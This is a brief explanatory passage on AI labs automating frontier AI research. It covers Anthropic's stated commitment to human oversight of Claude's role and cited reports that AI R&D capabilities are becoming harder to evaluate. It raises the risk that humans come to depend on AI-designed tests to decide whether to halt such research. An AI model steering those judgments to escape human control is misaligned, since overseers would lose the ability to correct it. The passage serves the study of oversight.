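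Anthropic says it has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight and understanding. Yang (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company is also considering changing its safety policy to preserve human control.

The ability to stop automated AI research is useful only if people can tell when to stop it, which depends on the evaluator. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If developers respond by having models design the tests for later models, people could still be able to stop the research but depend on AI to judge whether they should.
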